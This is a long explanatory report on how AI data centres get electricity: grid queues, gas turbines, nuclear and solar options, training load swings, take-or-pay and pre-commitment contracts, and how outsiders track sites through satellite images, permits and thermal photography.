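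The campus still completed 98.1% of its frontier training, the long runs that produce the most capable models. Smaller, interruptible jobs absorbed most of the cuts. This is partly because Lu and Xu set a much higher penalty for delaying frontier training than for delaying other jobs, but a real company would probably have the same priorities. If so, occasional cuts to protect the grid would do little to slow the training runs that concern AI regulators most. In the model, the grid operator knows only the requested power and the size of the connection, and nothing about the computing.

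PJM announced a connect-and-manage plan for large new loads in January 2026 and later renamed it "Interim Resource Adequacy Service", according to Mondaq's *PJM Board Directs FERC Filing On Reliability Backstop Procurement*. FERC rejected the plan in October, partly because it would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates. PJM's November filing proposes other services for new loads, including one that does not guarantee continuous supply.

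### Generating power on site

A developer who doesn't want to wait for the grid can build behind-the-meter generation, on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Ghosh and colleagues set out a three-phase plan. Gas turbines and batteries power the first buildings within about 24 months. The developer installs and tests the main transformers by about month 36, and the grid connection follows after 48–60 months. Some of the turbines then stay as backup. The middle phase looks optimistic, because the same paper gives a wait of 36–52 months for those transformers, so one ordered on the first day could arrive more than a year late.

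The turbines in this plan are mostly "aeroderivative", meaning they are adapted from aircraft engines. Each produces about 30–60 MW and takes 18–24 months to arrive. One mobile model can be ready within a day of reaching the site. Developers can add reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines and produce 5–18 MW each. Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which six turbines and twenty engines together supply 340 MW. A gigawatt would take three such sets, with hardly anything in reserve.

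Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, has counted 46 planned American data centres that would supply their own power, with a combined capacity of about 56 GW, or an average of 1.2 GW each. The total is more than three times the capacity of all the purpose-built AI sites that the IEA found operating worldwide in September 2026, so developers may never build much of what they have planned. In Ireland, the grid operator has required data centres of about 10 MW or more to have on-site or nearby generation since December 2025, according to Song and colleagues.

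### How many turbines does a gigawatt need?

Twenty 50 MW turbines produce 1 GW only when all of them are working. If each turbine is available 95% of the time and outages are independent, the chance that all twenty are working at any moment is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the site would fall short of a gigawatt most of the time.

With *N* turbines installed, the chance that at least 20 are working is the sum, for every *k* from 20 to *N*, of

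C(*N*, *k*) × 0.95ᵏ × 0.05ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* working turbines from *N*. Multiplying the remaining probability by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the expected shortfall.

| Turbines installed | Total capacity | Hours a year below 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 MW | 5,600 |
| 22 | 1,100 MW | 830 |
| 24 | 1,200 MW | 52 |
| 25 | 1,250 MW | 11 |
| 26 | 1,300 MW | 2 |

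An operator who wanted a nearly continuous gigawatt would therefore install about 26 turbines, 30% more capacity than the load. One who could pause some training jobs for a couple of days a year might install only 24.

The total of 26 turbines depends on these assumptions. Operators can schedule maintenance for times of low demand, so they need fewer spares. But hot air lowers a turbine's output, and if each turbine could produce only 45 MW on a summer afternoon, 23 would have to run instead of 20. Spares also wouldn't protect against a loss of gas. If a single pipeline supplied the site and failed, none of the turbines could run.

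A grid spreads its reserves over hundreds of plants and many fuels, so each customer pays for much less spare capacity than it would if it generated its own power. This is one reason many developers who start with gas turbines still apply for a grid connection.

### Fuel cells, nuclear plants and solar power

Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Each unit is small, so a gigawatt would take thousands of them. The failure of one would hardly matter, but they all depend on a gas supply. Manufacturers advertise delivery within months, but buyers have little experience of installing fuel cells at this scale.

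A large nuclear reactor produces about a gigawatt. Buying power from one that already operates avoids the wait for a new generator, although a new line from the plant to the campus would still need studies and construction. The purchase also adds no electricity to the grid, so other generators must replace the power that the plant's earlier customers used. Reopening a closed reactor does add supply, but few are in good enough condition. In 2024 Constellation announced that it would restart one at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, to supply Microsoft, and it expected the work to take until 2028. That reactor produces about 835 MW, less than a gigawatt campus needs. Reactors also stop for several weeks every 18 to 24 months to refuel, so a campus that relied on a single one would need another source during those weeks.

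A data centre running on solar power needs batteries for the night. In a sunny region, panels produce on average about a quarter of their maximum, so a steady gigawatt would need at least 4 GW of panels, on something like 100 square kilometres of land. A 14-hour night would take 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries. Ghosh and colleagues say that a shipping-container battery now stores about 6 megawatt-hours, so the site would need about 2,300 of them. At the $40–60 per kilowatt-hour they give, which probably excludes installation, the batteries would cost $560–840 million, only about 2% of the $38 billion a gigawatt of AI computing costs. Every cloudy day would take another 24 gigawatt-hours or some other source of power, so developers tend to keep gas or a grid connection as well.

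| Source | Time to power | Wait for main equipment | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 48–60 months | 36–52 months for transformers | High, though operators may order cuts |
| On-site gas turbines | About 24 months | 18–24 months | Depends on spares and the gas supply |
| Fuel cells | Months, according to manufacturers | Depends on manufacturers' backlogs | Many small units, but usually a shared gas supply |
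| Operating nuclear plant | Depends on the line to the site | None for the reactor | Steady between refuellings |
| Restarted nuclear plant | About four years in the Three Mile Island plan | Depends on the plant's condition | Steady between refuellings |
| Solar with batteries | No typical figure at this scale | 9–15 months for batteries | Poor in long cloudy spells without another source |

Gas turbines are the fastest large source for which Ghosh and colleagues give a waiting time. They take about two or three years less than a grid connection, and anyone who wants to control AI through grid connections has to account for this. Developers who use turbines still answer to some authorities, because they need air permits and a gas supply. xAI's turbines in Memphis were also easy to see from the air.

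### Why training makes power swing

A power source must handle swings in a site's demand as well as its average. Training causes these swings because chips working in step use much more power while calculating than while exchanging results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by fifty researchers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that the swings are growing and tests remedies on real hardware and in Microsoft's power simulator.

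Ghosh and colleagues show the pattern on one NVIDIA GB200 machine training a small language model, where power fluctuated several times within five seconds. Some dips last only milliseconds. If a fault delays the exchange of results, the chips may sit idle for several seconds. When a long run ends, demand can drop sharply unless another job is waiting.

If a training run used 600 MW while computing and 300 MW while exchanging data, the site's demand would swing by 300 MW, about the output of a medium-sized power plant, every few seconds or faster. NVIDIA says that power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Repeated swings can also cause resonance, in which the grid's own oscillations grow because demand is swinging at close to the grid's natural frequency.

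Some grid operators already limit such changes. Denmark's operator lets large loads change by up to 60 MW a minute, so a 300 MW change would have to take at least five minutes. Alberta's limit is only 10 MW a minute. ATC, an American transmission company, requires fast oscillations to stay below 25 MW, so the site in this example would have to cut its swing by more than 90%.

A site without a grid connection has a harder problem. Ghosh and colleagues say that a gas turbine can change its output by about 10–15% a minute. Twenty 50 MW turbines could therefore change their combined output by 100–150 MW a minute, but the example requires a change of 300 MW almost at once. Their design therefore puts large batteries beside the turbines. Lithium-ion batteries respond in about a tenth of a second, and capacitors can absorb even faster changes.

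Operators can also smooth demand at the chips. NVIDIA's GB200 chips have settings that limit how quickly power rises, keep it above a minimum, and delay its fall when work stops. Keeping power above the minimum uses electricity without doing useful calculation. It would also blur the regular pattern that an outsider with a power meter could use to detect that a site was training a model.

### The July 2026 disconnection

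A different danger arises when many data centres leave the grid at the same moment. A transmission line in northern Virginia failed at 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, according to *Three Points on One Interconnection* by kilovar1959, an engineer who writes a blog. Line failures are routine, and this one lowered the voltage for only a few AC cycles, a small fraction of a second. But the UPS systems in nearby data centres detected the dip and switched to batteries to protect the computers. Shafaqna's *Sudden power outage at Virginia data centers* reported that the local utility, Dominion Energy, also said the sites' own controls had disconnected them and started their backup supplies.

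Each site protected itself correctly, but together they removed a load from the grid that early estimates put at almost 3 GW. Howland's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026) gave 3.8 GW in August, and PJM (2026) put it at nearly 3.9 GW in November. It was the largest such event in PJM's history, equivalent to almost two-fifths of the roughly 10 GW of large computing loads that PJM serves.

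Power plants can't reduce their output that quickly. When supply exceeds demand, generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises. On 22 July it rose from its normal 60 cycles a second to almost 60.1. The disturbance took about ten minutes to settle, and sensors as far away as Chicago detected it. There was no widespread outage, but a larger loss of demand could push frequency or voltage far enough for power plants to disconnect themselves, which might start a blackout. According to PJM's September account, operators had to deal with spikes in both frequency and voltage that morning, and it was the third such event in two years.

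Protective equipment caused the event. Storage and web-hosting sites use this equipment too, and none of these reports attributes the event to AI training. But a single gigawatt campus could drop about a quarter as much load, and its many identical power supplies are likely to respond to a dip in the same way.

PJM has asked FERC to approve "ride-through" rules, which would require computing sites with loads above about 50 MW to stay connected through brief disturbances in voltage and frequency. The rules would apply from 16 January 2027. Existing sites would have a year to comply, and new ones would have to show that they meet the rules before connecting and operating.

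## Why is power contracted years before the chips arrive?

Getting a grid connection usually takes longer than building the data centre, so a company that wants both ready at once has to arrange the power first, often before it has ordered chips or even knows which generation it will use. The engineer Emeka Obikwelu writes in *The New Large-Load Compact* that a wait of several years can amount to a refusal even if the utility never says no. An energy pre-commitment is a binding payment, reservation or contract for power that a company makes before it installs the computing equipment.

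### What a day of delay costs

Chips lose value whether or not they have electricity. Of the $38 billion that a gigawatt of IT power costs in Epoch AI's model, $26 billion pays for servers and networking. If that equipment lasts five years and loses its value evenly, the loss is

$26 billion ÷ (5 × 365 days) ≈ $14.2 million a day.

The electricity costs far less. For a typical American site with 1 GW of IT power, Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and average use of 71% of capacity. The daily bill is then

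1,000,000 kW × 24 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 × $0.0834 ≈ $1.6 million.

The equipment therefore loses almost nine times as much value each day as the electricity costs. The ratio depends on how long the equipment stays useful, which nobody knows for chips this new. A three-year life would raise the loss to about $24 million a day, and a seven-year life would lower it to about $10 million, still six times the electricity bill.

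This simple division leaves out the return that investors expect. Epoch AI includes it by multiplying the purchase price by a "capital recovery factor" to get a yearly cost. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility. At those rates, the $26 billion of equipment costs about $17 million a day, and the $12 billion facility costs about $4 million a day.

These losses fall on companies whose chips have already arrived. A company that learns of a power delay early enough can postpone its order or send the chips elsewhere. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, that Texas's pause on new connections could delay 49.8 GW of data centres and cost them up to $15 billion. That is at most about $300 million per gigawatt, or what idle equipment would lose in three weeks. The estimate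 may be low because most of the projects had no chips waiting.

Companies will pay extra to get power sooner. T&D World's *Google, Ohio Power Propose $10.8M Voluntary Transmission Upgrade Initiative to Add Capacity* reported that Google has offered $10.8 million for better conductors on power lines in Columbus, Ohio. If regulators approve, Google would receive 24 MW about two years early. Computing equipment that uses 24 MW would depreciate by $10.8 million in about a month.

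The same arithmetic explains why a company might agree to pay for power it doesn't use. If the site in Epoch AI's model had to pay for 85% of its maximum electricity use for a year and used none, it would lose about $700 million, roughly the cost of leaving its equipment idle for seven weeks.

### What companies sign

Pre-commitments take several forms, and only some of them deliver electricity to a particular site.

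| Form | Who is bound | For how long | Cost of leaving | Physical power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection deposit | Developer, to the utility | Until the site connects | In Texas, at least 20% of the deposit plus the utility's spending | No, it holds a place on the grid |
| Take-or-pay utility contract | Customer and utility | Up to 12 years at AEP Ohio, longer by agreement | Minimum charges for years ahead | Yes, through the grid |
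| Power purchase agreement | Buyer and power plant owner | Commonly 10–20 years | Set by each contract | Sometimes; many only settle a price |
| Turbine reservation | Buyer and manufacturer | Until delivery | Usually some or all of the deposit | No, only equipment |
| Plant built for one customer | Plant owner and campus operator | 20 years for Chevron and Microsoft | Set by each contract, probably high | Yes, directly |

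Connection deposits are the cheapest of these. Under rules that took effect in October 2026, a large customer in Texas pays a study fee of $100,000 and a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt, according to Ryan McEntush of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. If the project falls two years behind, the grid operator can give its capacity to someone else. The developer then forfeits 20% of the deposit (at least $10 million for a gigawatt) plus whatever the utility has already spent. The equipment for such a campus would lose more than that $10 million in one idle day. The deposit typically backs only the upgrades for that project, not the costlier regional lines that all customers share.

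Take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for a minimum amount even if it uses less, are much harder to leave. AEP Ohio, a utility owned by American Electric Power (AEP), has required them for new data centres of 25 MW or more since July 2025. Its *Data Center Tariff*, a standard list of prices and conditions approved by its regulator, requires a customer with a gigawatt under contract to pay for at least 850 MW (85%) each month. The previous minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys.

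The contract lasts eight years after a build-up period of up to four. The customer can leave early only after five of those eight years, and then owes another 36 months of minimum charges. With a four-year build-up, the customer can leave after year nine of 12 at the earliest, and the fee covers the remaining three years, so leaving early saves none of the minimum charges.

A customer must also post collateral worth half of its minimum charges for the full term, unless it has both strong credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. The largest technology companies may meet that test, but a new developer will usually need a guarantee or a wealthy sponsor to co-sign the contract. A customer that wants less power can ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre, but it can't charge the recipient more than the transfer costs. This makes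 it hard to profit by reserving capacity and reselling it.

AEP Ohio's contract mainly secures delivery. Ohio customers can choose who supplies their energy, and the utility buys it only for those who don't choose. In August 2026 the state's regulator ordered data centres to give 180 days' notice before they return to this default service, and to pay the full cost of the energy AEP Ohio then buys for them, according to The VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026). A data centre in Ohio may therefore have one contract for delivery and a separate one for the electricity.

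The second contract is often a power purchase agreement (PPA), in which a company agrees to buy electricity from a particular plant. In a physical PPA, the company takes the plant's electricity, usually over the grid. In a financial PPA, the plant sells its output on the market, and the two sides settle the difference from an agreed price:

payment to the plant = (agreed price − market price) × electricity generated.

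If the agreed price is $50 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $40, the company pays the plant $10 for each megawatt-hour. If the market price rises to $65, the plant pays the company $15. The data centre, which may be in another state, buys its power from its local utility throughout. The servers would therefore keep running if a financial PPA ended, though the company's costs would change, and perhaps its claims to use clean energy.

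McEntush writes that for about a decade, Amazon combined ordinary utility service with long-term power contracts that matched its electricity use on paper. This worked because utilities had spare capacity on their networks. Now almost any large new user needs a network upgrade, and a contract with a distant plant doesn't reserve the transmission capacity to deliver its power to the data centre.

Turbine reservations and plants built for one customer avoid that problem because the generator is next to the computers. A reservation buys a place in a manufacturer's production schedule, usually on private terms. The research firm SemiAnalysis is tracking orders for 75 GW of behind-the-meter equipment, according to McEntush. A buyer can send a turbine to a different site, so an order is weaker evidence of where a data centre will be than a grid application is.

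### Deals in late 2026

Amazon's contract with Talen Energy covers up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and runs to 2042. Amazon had bought a campus next to the plant, and Talen wanted to send the campus more power directly. FERC rejected this after other utilities argued that the campus would avoid grid fees and leave other customers to pay more of the fixed costs. The companies restructured the deal, and McEntush reports that Amazon now pays for delivery like any other customer. The contract adds no new supply because the reactors were already running.

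Chevron plans to build a gas plant beside a Microsoft campus in West Texas under a 20-year agreement. The campus will not use the Texas grid at first, although Chevron has applied for a connection. Chevron has not yet made its final investment decision, so the agreement doesn't guarantee that it will build the plant. It has said that the state's pause on permits could delay the decision until 2027, but it still expects to produce power by 2028. Elsewhere in Texas, Vantage is already building a campus with 1.4 GW of computing for Oracle and OpenAI, designed to run on its own gas supply. McEntush noticed that the site plan also includes a switchyard beside a high-voltage line.

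The largest of these deals is in Piketon, Ohio, where SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, plans a 10.4 GW campus. AEP completed the commercial contracts in the third quarter of 2026, according to BIC Magazine's *AEP selects Jacobs and WSP to lead $37B transmission grid expansion*. Existing lines will supply the first 800 MW. Three new lines of about 3.2 GW each should follow in late 2028, 2029 and 2030, at a total cost of $5 billion, which the customer will repay over 20 years. AEP plans to start construction in early 2027 but is still seeking approvals from PJM, FERC and the state.

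At full size, the Piketon campus would draw about as much power as all of AEP Ohio's customers did at their recent peaks. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reports that the campus was also the main reason AEP's contracted large loads, across all the states it serves, rose 22% to 84 GW. Even a count of signed contracts can depend heavily on one customer, since an eighth of that total would disappear if SB Energy cancelled.

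### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new power supplies for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades those sites need. They also agreed to negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates whether or not they use the power.

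That last promise is take-or-pay in principle, but the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) sets no minimum percentage, contract length or penalty. The law firm Perkins Coie describes the pledge as industry self-commitment rather than a new legal mandate. It covers only the companies that signed it, which do not include SB Energy, whereas AEP Ohio's tariff applies to every new data centre above its threshold. None of the commitments concerns what the companies compute.

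Energy market experts doubted that the pledge would protect household bills (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026, *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge*). The signatories' earlier conduct gives some reason for doubt. According to *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), by the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had opposed the settlement behind AEP Ohio's tariff and proposed an alternative that would have moved more of the cost to households. Still, the chair of Ohio's utility commission cited the pledge in August, when the commission issued its order on default service.

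### Why requests are poor forecasts

A request to connect costs much less than a contract, so it is weaker evidence that anyone will build. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had 63 GW of large customers in its connection queue at the end of 2024, according to Latitude Media. ERCOT's chief executive told state senators that the queue had reached about 474 GW by June 2026, and that some 90% of it was data centres (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). The grid's record demand is a little over 90 GW.

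The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that joining the queue took little more than filling in an information form. Developers often apply at several sites for a project they intend to build only once. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, now requires applicants to show that they control a site and to disclose duplicate requests within the state, according to *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). But a developer choosing between Texas, Ohio and Virginia could still enter the same project in all three states' queues.

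ERCOT began sorting the requests in the summer of 2026, before its first joint study of large customers. In July, 315 projects totalling 274 GW had no earlier study that would qualify them for the joint one. In September, ERCOT excluded 302 GW and provisionally accepted the rest in two tiers, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT (2026) also publishes how much power it has approved large customers to draw, and how much they use.

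| Stage in Texas | Power | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 474 GW | June 2026 | Vegas |
| Provisionally accepted for the joint study | 194 GW | September 2026 | The National Law Review |
| Top tier of those accepted | 66 GW | September 2026 | The National Law Review |
| Approved to draw power | 8.9 GW | June 2026 | ERCOT |
| Highest use observed that month | 4.0 GW | June 2026 | ERCOT |

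Many projects are years from completion, and a site with approval may fill with computers gradually, so the last two rows don't show that 99% of requests will fail. But a forecast based on the first row would be badly wrong. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

In Ohio, a small fee and a land requirement removed more than half of the power requests from data centre developers. AEP Ohio had 30,000 MW of requests, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). Only about 13,000 MW remained after the utility required developers to control their land and pay up to $100,000 for an engineering study. Once developers saw the full terms, they signed contracts for 5,642 MW, 19% of the original figure. AEP Ohio had already signed 12,219 MW before the tariff,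 so it still expects almost 18,000 MW by 2035.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's supreme court, disputes this account, saying that AEP used the 30,000 MW figure only in the media and never in its planning forecasts. If so, the tariff removed less real demand than it appears to have. The later drop from 13,000 to 5,642 MW is stronger evidence that it removed real demand, because the developers involved had paid for studies. But some of them may have moved to another utility or chosen on-site power, so the drop doesn't mean the country will have that much less computing.

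Other regulators may follow Ohio. Texas is considering a standard contract that would charge large customers a minimum bill based on their contracted peak demand, and is taking comments until 14 December 2026. If more utilities adopt such terms, their lists of signed customers should become a better guide to what companies will build.

### How much warning do contracts give?

Signed contracts could give a government earlier warning of a new data centre than construction does. Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction starts, so most of its coverage is limited to the next two or three years. AEP's contracts already cover demand up to 2031, and AEP Ohio's extend to 2035. An official with access to the Piketon contract would know the due date of each of the three power lines years before satellites could photograph the cooling equipment.

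The warning is mostly about electricity, however. For many of the requests in its queue, ERCOT knows little beyond the megawatts, the timing and a rough location, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. A signed contract identifies a customer and sets a firmer schedule. But the customer may be a developer without a tenant, and a tenant may not have chosen its chips. An official could tell that someone intends to run a very large data centre in 2030, but not which company will train models there or how much computing power the site will have.

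The public knows less about data centre projects than the grid operator does. By early December 2026, 95% of the projects in an audit ordered by the Texas governor had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six of more than 400 were willing to publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Local officials can lack basic information too. McEntush reports that commissioners in Hood County, Texas, had to consider a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without knowing which company was behind it. Companies use code names partly because landowners raise their prices for a famous buyer.

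### Do early contracts make later limits harder?

Early commitments also raise the cost of changing course. Suppose a government ordered a site with 1 GW of IT power to run at half its capacity for a year. Half the equipment would stand idle and lose about $2.6 billion in value. If the operator also had to pay for 85% of its maximum electricity use, the electricity it paid for but didn't use would cost about $0.3 billion at Epoch AI's price. Most of the company's loss would therefore come from the idle chips, and the power contract would add about a tenth to that amount.

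The contract matters more because it would give utilities, their other customers and local towns a reason to oppose a limit on computing, whatever they thought about AI. A utility that has built lines for one campus wants that campus to keep paying. If it stops, other customers may have to cover the cost. Towns come to rely on the tax revenue. Kern writes that, according to Oracle's representatives, Abilene will collect about $30 million a year from the Stargate campus even after a tax reduction.

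Take-or-pay terms may weaken some of that opposition. AEP Ohio's data centre customers owe their minimum charges even if they choose to reduce or suspend their service, and many have posted collateral. If an order to cut computing left those charges in force, the company would keep paying for the unused lines and households wouldn't have to. The company might argue in court that the order excused it from paying, so a government planning such an order would want to settle that question in advance.

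Any limit would cost a developer much less if it were imposed before the chips arrive. At that stage, a Texas developer that lost its grid capacity would forfeit at least $10 million per gigawatt, plus the utility's costs. Two years later, the same site might hold $26 billion of equipment for each gigawatt of IT power. The company could move some servers to another campus, but not the buildings and power lines. If it had known about the limit when it signed, it could have bought fewer chips or planned a second site.

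Chevron's plant is a small example of such a delay, although the Texas pause had nothing to do with limiting AI. The pause came before Chevron had committed the money to build, so the company could still postpone its decision.

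## What can outsiders find and observe?

Outsiders who can't read a company's power contracts can still look for its buildings. They can follow construction well once they know where a site is, but they have more trouble finding a site that nobody has reported, or telling whether the computers in a finished building are running.

### How people find a site

Epoch AI usually starts from a written lead, such as a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or an entry in another database. For example, it learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. It then searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. It also finds some sites by accident, as when it came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part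 of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park.

Knowing the county makes the search much cheaper. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study by an imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's database. Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometres, so covering it at the lowest price would cost just under $30,000. Covering the 48 contiguous states once at that price would cost about $120 million, and someone would still have to examine the images. Free images are often old or too coarse to show whether a building is a data centre or a warehouse.

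The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are not well suited to finding data centres without a lead, because even a very large one may look too much like other industrial buildings for an analyst to identify it.

Photographs can't reveal a planned data centre before construction starts. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how the company searched for American sites at this stage. Planned power plants appear in public connection queues that anyone can download, but Cleanview found no such queue for data centres. Developers also use obscure holding companies to hide their involvement for as long as they can. Meta, for example, has used one called Wildcat LLC.

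### What a data centre looks like from above

To tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory, Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. How much an analyst can see in an image depends on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The table combines guidance from Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists.

| Feature | Appearance | Resolution needed | What can mislead |
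|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and new buildings | Bare soil, then large pale roofs | About 10 m | Warehouses and housing estates start the same way |
| Substation | Grey slab with transformers, steel frames and cables | About 50 cm | It may be indoors, or serve a neighbour |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans, close to the halls | About 50 cm | They resemble other container-like equipment |
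| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | About 50 cm | Air-cooled condensers can look similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with many small fans | 30 cm or finer to count the fans | Some designs show no obvious fans |

Image resolution matters for identifying individual cooling fans. A 5.5-metre fan on one of Google's cooling towers in Omaha spans 11 pixels in an image with 50 cm pixels. A one-metre chiller fan would span only two, so an analyst might not be able to distinguish it from the fan next to it.

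A building of the right size that has truck bays around its edges and none of this equipment is probably a warehouse. The features can look different outside the United States. Substations in China are often inside rectangular buildings with cables coming out, and those in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) may be indoors because of the heat.

### Following construction at Ajman

Construction changes a wide area of land over months, so even coarse images can show its progress. The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free, frequent images at ten-metre resolution, which is enough to tell when land was cleared and when buildings appeared. Finer images show the foundations, steel frame, roof, walls and outdoor equipment. Before the roof goes on, an analyst may be able to estimate the number of rack rows from markings on the foundations.

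The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images of a site in Ajman, in the UAE, with the developer's announcements. Khazna Data Centers announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground there on a 100 MW data centre for AI. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground inside it.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, though builders had 18 more days before the announcement. But on 28 May they still seemed to be laying concrete over the base, and on 22 August the eastern end of the main building was still bare foundation. Khazna may have meant something narrower than the building's frame, but if it meant the frame, the announcement was at least four months early.

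Khazna had first promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In the same April update, it gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase. An outsider could therefore have learned about the delay from the company. The images added an independent check on progress, which would matter more with a developer that didn't admit to being late.

### What permits and company statements add

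Permit applications describe what a company intends to build, including parts that do not yet appear in images. American data centres normally need an air permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number of generators and the power of each. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest AI sites. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

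Local governments differ in what they put online, and plans change after a company files them. Permits therefore work best together with images. For example, a company may have a permit for eight buildings when images show that it has cleared land for only two.

Companies sometimes disclose facts that photographs can't show. Crusoe, which built Stargate Abilene, published the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in its 2024 impact report. Elon Musk has posted several times about xAI's sites. In one database entry quoted by 404 Media, Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 GPUs were operating because the turbines looked connected, little construction remained around them, and Musk had posted about the site. The number almost certainly came from Musk, since the GPUs were indoors, so an entry like this is not wholly independent of the company.

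### Is the site running?

A finished data centre may wait months for power or chips, and it looks much the same from above whether its computers are on or off. Spinning cooling fans are one sign that they are on. Many satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* reports smears on many fans, as well as cars parked at the entrances, as "strong evidence" that two buildings are operational, and Epoch AI credits the site with 133 MW of IT power. In *Meta Huntsville*, Epoch AI credits that site with no computing capacity because only a few fans have smears and construction equipment is still present.

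These signs are useful but indirect. Fans may run during tests before the servers arrive, and a busy site may need few of them on a cold day. The Federation of American Scientists gives parked vehicles little weight because they show only that staff are probably there. It considers satellite images better for tracking construction than operations.

Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, which record heat instead of visible light, to work out when a site starts running. Satellites can also take thermal images, but much less sharp ones. The London company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of 3.5 metres in March 2026. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that such images can show a data centre starting up days or weeks before any public announcement, but it is advertising the company's own product. The published demonstration was only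 a single image of a cryptocurrency mine in Texas, taken by an earlier satellite whose camera later failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. A thermal image alone may not distinguish such a mine from an AI data centre, because the computers in both give off heat.

### The turbines at Memphis

Aerial images had a larger effect at xAI's first Memphis data centre, which opened in mid-2024 and ran partly on gas turbines. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposed the turbines, commissioned a flight over the site. The photographs showed 35 turbines. Thermal images showed 33 of them giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025). The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) said local officials had claimed that xAI was running only 15. Contradicting that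 claim took thermal images, because ordinary photographs could establish only how many turbines were on the site.

The equipment was simple. Floodlight's *Inside the reporting* describes a photographer in an aeroplane with a handheld thermal camera.

In August 2024 the Shelby County Health Department said that xAI's turbines had no air permit, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024). Later that month campaigners wrote to the department about nearly 20 turbines for which xAI had apparently not applied for any permit (*Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024)). These reports contradict the Federation of American Scientists, which writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and clearly violated them by installing 35. The figure of 15 comes from xAI's January 2025 application for permanent turbines, DeSmog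 reported. The department approved that application on 2 July 2025, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper.

In April 2025, xAI had no permitted number of turbines to exceed, because the dispute was about whether it needed a permit at all. The photographs could show how many turbines there were, but not which rule applied to them. Fortune (2025) reported that officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days, while a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center said no such exemption existed for turbines. According to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that appealed against the permit, the Health Department later relied on an exemption for "nonroad engines", a category that usually covers things like construction equipment.

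By 19 October 2025, a satellite image showed only 12 turbines at the Memphis site, within the permitted 15. The Federation of American Scientists takes this as evidence that xAI was complying. But on 1 August xAI had begun installing turbines without air permits at Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi, according to a legal notice from the environmental law group Earthjustice. Southaven eventually had at least 27 turbines. Someone watching only Memphis would have thought that xAI had stopped running unpermitted turbines. In late January 2026, journalists flew a thermal drone over Southaven and filmed unpermitted turbines running, nearly two weeks after the US Environmental Protection Agency had reiterated that they needed a permit in advance (Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*).

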